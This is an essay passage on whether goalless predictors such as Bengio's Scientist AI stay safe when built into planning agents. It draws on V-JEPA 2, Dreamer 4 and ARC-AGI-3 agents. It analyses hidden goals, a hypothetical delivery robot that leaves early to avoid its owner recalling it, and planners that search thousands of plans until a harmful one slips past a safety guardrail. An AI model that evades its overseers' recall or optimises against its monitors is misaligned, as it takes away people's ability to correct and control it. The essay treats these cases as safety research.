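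The same article gives an example that bears more directly on hidden goals, in which a detective who can't lie takes a pill that makes him believe the earth is flat so that he can infiltrate a society of flat-earthers. His plan is deceptive even though he believes everything he tells them. The example addresses a worry that Owain Evans and colleagues raised in 2021, that requiring a system to say what it believes gives it an incentive to change its beliefs. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues reply that a fully honest agent wouldn't take the pill. But a predictor doesn't choose its training. If training selected its beliefs for their effects, it would still steer people while reporting those beliefs faithfully. Consequence-invariance is meant to prevent this, so it matters more to the safety case than honest reporting does.

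Other critics think the Scientist AI proposal draws too sharp a line between agents and predictors. They would put training methods on a scale, from a system that learns over several years from a company's share price, with constant feedback from the world, to one that learns from a fixed record and whose outputs have no effect. Even some critics agree that training on a fixed record is less likely to produce an agent for a given amount of computing power. But if a predictor needs much more computing power to reach the same ability, the extra training might restore some of the agency, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

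### What experiments could show

Bengio and colleagues report no experiments on the Predictor. LawZero (2026) announced in July that it will use computing resources donated by NVIDIA to train and evaluate the main components of Scientist AI at scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a book excerpt favourable to the project, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. For now, the best evidence that accurate prediction needn't produce goals comes from much simpler systems such as the Othello network.

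The paper describes a way to test the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare. Researchers would train many Predictors from different random starting points, group them by loss and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would be much weaker evidence for it, because if one Predictor in a million were dangerous, a search of a thousand would find none about 99.9% of the time. Researchers could also check whether anything that training responds to, such as the size of the gradients, predicts which Predictors in a group are dangerous. If it did, $C_{\text{bad}}$ might be large.

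Self-fulfilling forecasts are easier to study. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial cases in which a prediction affects its own outcome, so that the Predictor can learn how this works. Researchers could use similar cases to test a Predictor trained on a fixed record. They would ask it for a single forecast when either of two forecasts would come true if the Predictor made it. If it kept choosing the more predictable outcome when nothing in the record favoured that choice, it would be doing something the theory says its training gives it no reason to do.

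## How a world model becomes part of an agent

Even a predictor that passed such tests could become part of an agent. Someone only has to write a program that uses it to predict the result of each possible action, then carries out the action with the best predicted result. Critics of goalless AI conclude that it offers little safety, because a customer can add a goal in an afternoon to a predictor that developers may have spent years keeping free of goals. The strength of this argument depends on how much the customer has to add and whether the resulting system is as dangerous as an agent trained to have goals.

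### The planning loop

The standard way to plan with a world model is called model-predictive control. The program starts from the present state $s$ and proposes many sequences of actions, each $T$ steps long. It runs the world model on each sequence, scores the predicted states with a utility function $U$, and finds the sequence with the highest expected total:

$$(a_1^*, \dots, a_T^*) = \arg\max_{a_1, \dots, a_T}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{T} U(\hat{s}_k)\right], \qquad \hat{s}_k \sim P(\cdot \mid \hat{s}_{k-1}, a_k), \quad \hat{s}_0 = s.$$

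It then carries out only the first action, $a_1^*$, observes what happened, and plans again from there.

Planning again after each step helps because the model makes mistakes and unexpected things happen. Suppose the bridge and the road to the market both start at an inn by the river. In the evening, the best plan is to walk to the inn and then cross the bridge, which gets the traveller to the market on time with probability 0.75. If he plans again at the inn, he can see whether the river has flooded. He takes the bridge when the ground is dry and the road when it isn't, so his chance rises to $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.6 = 0.825$.

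A few lines of Python turn the forecaster into a planner:

```python
def forecast(route, flood):
    if route == "bridge":
        return 0.9 * (1 - flood) + 0.3 * flood
    return 0.6

def plan(flood, utility):
    def score(route):
        p = forecast(route, flood)
        return p * utility["on time"] + (1 - p) * utility["late"]
    return max(["bridge", "road"], key=score)
```

The first function is the forecaster, and the second contains everything the planner adds. With a flood probability of 0.25, `plan` returns "bridge" when the goal is to be on time and "road" when the goal is to be late.

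Planning is usually harder than in this example. The program compares only two routes, but a choice between two actions at each of 20 steps gives more than a million sequences, and the model's errors grow as it predicts further ahead. The forecaster also already predicts the effect of choosing a route. A model trained only on passive observations may not predict what an action would change, in which case it needs more training before it can be used for planning.

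### A video model that moves a robot arm

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) shows how much more training a world model can need to become part of an agent. The model, built mainly at Meta, first learned from over a million hours of internet video by predicting hidden parts of each clip. It predicts an abstract summary of the missing part instead of its pixels, so it can ignore details such as the position of every blade of grass. At this stage, its predictions did not take actions into account.

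The team then froze the part that summarises images and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with records of its movements. The predictor learned to estimate the next summary from the current one and the arm's movement. The data contained no rewards and no labels showing what the arm was meant to do or whether it had succeeded.

To give the arm a goal, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The planner looks for movements that minimise

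$$\left\| P(a_{1:T};\, s, z) - z_g \right\|_1,$$

where $s$ is the position of the robot's hand, $z$ is the summary of what the camera sees now, $z_g$ is the summary of the photograph and $P$ is the predicted summary after the movements. In the timed tests, the planner looked one movement ahead. It sampled 800 movements, kept the best, sampled again near those, and did this ten times before moving the arm and starting over.

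The table compares the results with those of Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot movements without planning. Each figure averages ten trials in each of two laboratories, neither of which appeared in the robot data.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 with planner |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
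| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

Choosing each movement took 16 seconds. When Assran and colleagues used the same planning method with Cosmos, a model that generates video, choosing each movement took four minutes even with a tenth as many samples, and the arm never managed to pick up an object and place it. A world model can therefore be too slow to be useful for planning.

V-JEPA 2 had limits too. The team had to try several camera positions by hand to find one that worked. For the pick-and-place tasks, they also supplied photographs of two intermediate stages, because the planner couldn't look far enough ahead to find those stages itself.

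The critics are right that adding a goal took little work compared with building the model. But the agent was weak, largely because the model couldn't predict accurately over many steps. A better model would make the same planning loop more capable, so as models predict better, people can build better agents from them.

### Practising inside a model

An agent can also use a world model before it acts and then act without simulating anything, as in the Dyna method. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent called Dreamer 4 this way to play the video game Minecraft, without having it play the real game during training. They first trained a world model on 2,541 hours of recorded human play. They then added a policy and a component that predicts reward for a given task, such as mining iron. Finally, they trained the policy in games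 simulated by the world model, adjusting it toward actions that led to more predicted reward.

One test of Dreamer 4 was to find a diamond in Minecraft, which takes an experienced human player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 found one in 0.7 percent of 1,000 hour-long games and was the first agent to do so without practising in the real game. It made an iron pickaxe, an earlier step, in 29 percent of games, compared with 11 percent for an agent that started from a vision-language model and imitated human players.

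The world model learned mostly from video alone. When Hafner and colleagues included the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, the model predicted the effects of actions 85 or 100 percent as well as it did with all the actions, depending on the measure.

The design also keeps the task from biasing the predictions, because information about the task reaches the policy but can't directly affect the predicted images. The researchers trained those predictions on ordinary play instead of selected successes, which would have made the model too optimistic. During the imagined practice, they changed only the policy and its estimates of future reward. They note that letting practice change the whole network gave slightly better results but took more computation. So a developer who wants the best agent has some reason to give up the separation between predicting and choosing.

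### Agents that write their own models

In other cases the agent comes first and builds a world model for its own use. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover what each action does and what counts as winning. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) tested versions of a coding agent on the 25 public games.

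One version only had to keep a written description of how the game worked. The most elaborate version also had to write a program that simulated the game, check that it reproduced every recorded screen exactly, and use it to plan. The score compares the number of actions the agent needed with the number that people needed on their first attempt. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the results were:

| Version | Reasoning effort | Score | Levels solved (of 183) | Actions |
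|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | Very high | 92.3 | 178 | – |
| Checked simulator | Very high | 99.0 | 183 | 8,347 |
| Written description | Maximum | 96.0 | 183 | 10,111 |
| Checked simulator | Maximum | 98.8 | 183 | 7,758 |

People needed 17,135 actions for the same levels. The games were public before OpenAI released this model, so its training data may have included material about them.

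The simulator helped, but the agent could solve every level without one. It may still have simulated the game, since with only a written description it could run short programs of its own and think through the moves. In earlier tests with GPT-5.5, Rodionov found that requiring a simulator without the checks lowered the score. Even a simulator that matches every past screen can be wrong about the next one, and in one game the version with the checks scored 4.8, while the version with only a written description scored 90.6.

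These agents already had instructions to complete the games, so their goal didn't come from the simulator. They also show that withholding ready-made world models from a capable agent may not achieve much, since the agent can write its own while it plays.

### Tools and the pressure to make them agents

The dispute over whether people can keep useful AI from becoming an agent is older than any of these systems. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, for overlooking the difference between an agent and a tool. Google Maps, for example, calculates and displays a good route but doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky proposed that a powerful "tool AI" could likewise work out which action would best serve some purpose, then show people the answer, its likely effects and the alternatives.

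Karnofsky's tool does more than the forecaster because it corresponds to the whole Python program, including `plan`. It differs from an agent only in that a person carries out the answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, replied that a tool can't show people every effect of a complicated plan, so it would need information about which effects they care about. That is a serious problem for plans that nobody can check, but not for a choice between a bridge and a road.

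The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that people would turn tools into agents anyway. One reason he gave was that a system that has to wait for human approval is slower, and so less competitive. If a person took one second to approve each of the 24,000 actions it takes to find a diamond in Minecraft, the approvals alone would take six hours and 40 minutes. People could approve whole plans instead, but they would give up control over the details.

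Gwern's other reason was that agents learn better, since they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to think. Chu and colleagues give this some support, writing that the experience an agent gathers improves a world model where accuracy matters most for decisions. The ARC-AGI-3 games are an extreme case, because a player can learn the rules only by acting. But V-JEPA 2 and Dreamer 4 learned mostly from recordings of people's actions, so agents have less of an advantage where good recordings already exist.

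Both of Gwern's reasons concern what people will choose to build. They don't show that a tool develops goals if people leave it alone, and Karnofsky's distinction could be correct even if nobody in a competitive market respected it.

Companies' work in late 2026 partly fits Gwern's prediction. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduced a model that generates and reconstructs three-dimensional scenes, and named helping robots plan actions as one purpose of such models. Atlas itself responds to camera movements but does not plan actions. World Labs released it on 12 November and lets outside developers build it into their own applications. In September, World Labs (2026) agreed to join the chipmaker AMD and expected the deal to close by the end of the year.

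AMI Labs, founded by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who co-wrote *V-JEPA 2*, has disclosed less. According to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch story, a vice-president of the company said in September that it was in a "research and building phase" and wasn't discussing product plans. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes a wider interest in world models among people who find language models too limited. So the companies are openly interested in robots, but they also sell world models for uses that don't need a planner, such as making games and films.

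### An oracle and the people who follow it

Another argument against relying on oracles is that an oracle and the people who follow its advice already form an agent. If the traveller always takes the route with the higher forecast chance of arriving on time, he and the forecaster together choose the same routes as the planner whose goal is to arrive on time.

The main reply is that an agent chooses its outputs to bring about an outcome, so it changes them when people resist. Suppose the traveller distrusts all advice and does the opposite of what he hears. An adviser that wanted him to be on time and understood this habit would recommend the road, so that he would take the bridge. The forecaster would still report 0.75 for the bridge and 0.60 for the road, and he would go by the road. (This leaves aside self-fulfilling forecasts, where the report itself affects the result.)

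The reply is right about the forecaster, but less clearly right about the forecaster and the traveller together, because they can overcome some obstacles. If someone closes the bridge, the traveller asks for a new forecast and finds another way. But if he decides to stay at home, the forecaster does nothing to change his mind. The pair then stops trying to reach the market, because only the traveller wanted to go there.

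An automatic planning loop lacks this protection. Suppose the planner controls a delivery robot whose owner wakes at seven and calls it back on three mornings in ten. If the robot leaves at seven, its chance of reaching the market on time by the bridge is $0.7 \times 0.75 = 0.525$. If it leaves at six, before the owner is awake, the chance is 0.75. A planner that scores only arriving on time will leave at six. The robot avoids its owner because the world model correctly predicted what the owner would do, although nobody gave the robot that goal and the world model doesn't have it either. A model that predicted people less well would have made the robot less evasive.

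People can also give up their protection without building a loop themselves. If someone asks an oracle which control program would be most likely to get the robot to market, and installs the program it gives without reading it, that program may be an agent even if the oracle answered truthfully.

### Bengio's proposal for a safe agent

Bengio now says that an honest predictor can be the basis of a capable agent. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, recorded in April 2026, Bengio conceded that he had overemphasized systems without agency when presenting Scientist AI, given the demand for agents. His first step is to have the predictor supervise other companies' agents.

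The next step would be to use the predictor to choose actions as well. A program would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then choose based on those estimates. Bengio said that the mathematics behind the predictor's safety, together with a modified form of training, could give such an agent the same kind of guarantees.

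Bengio and colleagues don't prove this in their July 2026 paper. They leave a safety case for such agents to future work, so the claim is a research plan. Wiblin reports that critics doubt the approach would be as solid in practice and expect it to arrive too late to matter.

If engineers train the Predictor without rewarding it for the effects of its answers, placing it inside a planner doesn't undo that training, so part of the safety argument should still apply. But training the Predictor further on the agent's successes and failures would reward it for those effects, and the modified training would need its own safety argument.

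The agent also has problems that the predictor didn't have. A program that picked the action most likely to achieve both goals could accept too much risk. Suppose the bridge gives the traveller a 0.74 chance of arriving on time and unharmed, but a 1 in 100 chance of drowning, while the road gives him a 0.60 chance of arriving on time and no danger. The program would choose the bridge. To prevent this, it needs a separate limit on harm, such as a maximum 1 in 1,000 chance of drowning.

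In the Predictor's guardrail, silence is the cautious choice, but an agent may not have that option. A self-driving car on a motorway can't just do nothing, and Bengio and colleagues note that an agent needs a cautious default action instead.

Searching through many plans also makes rare mistakes much more dangerous. Suppose that a planner compares 10,000 plans, 100 of which are harmful, and that the harmful ones serve the user's goal best because they cut corners. A guardrail that recognises each harmful plan with probability 0.99 will miss at least one with probability

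$$1 - 0.99^{100} = 0.63,$$

if its mistakes are independent. The planner then picks a plan the guardrail missed, because it scores highest. If someone instead submitted a single plan at random, the chance of a harmful one getting through would be only $0.01 \times 0.01$, or 1 in 10,000. The predictor is the same in both cases and has no wish to deceive anyone.

The definition of harm faces the same pressure. Bengio and colleagues say that defining harm well enough to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but that their purposes don't require a perfect definition. That is reasonable for a predictor if nobody selects its forecasts for getting past the guardrail. But a planner that searches thousands of plans for one that passes will tend to find plans that cause harms the definition leaves out.

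Engineers could respond by limiting the search, making the guardrail stricter as the number of plans grows, or checking the chosen plan without relying on the same predictor. *AI Safety* recommends something like the last option. In its example, an agent proposes to install a software patch, the predictor estimates the consequences, and a separate layer compares them with fixed safety limits before allowing the installation. *AI Safety* treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

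The critics are therefore right that a goalless predictor doesn't make an agent built on it safe, but it does make some dangers easier to find. When training has mixed prediction and choice in one network, nobody can directly read the network's objective. The delivery robot's objective, by contrast, is a line of code that the owner can read and change. He can also use the forecaster to predict what would have happened if the robot had left at seven, and the forecaster has no goal that would lead it to omit that he might have called the robot back.
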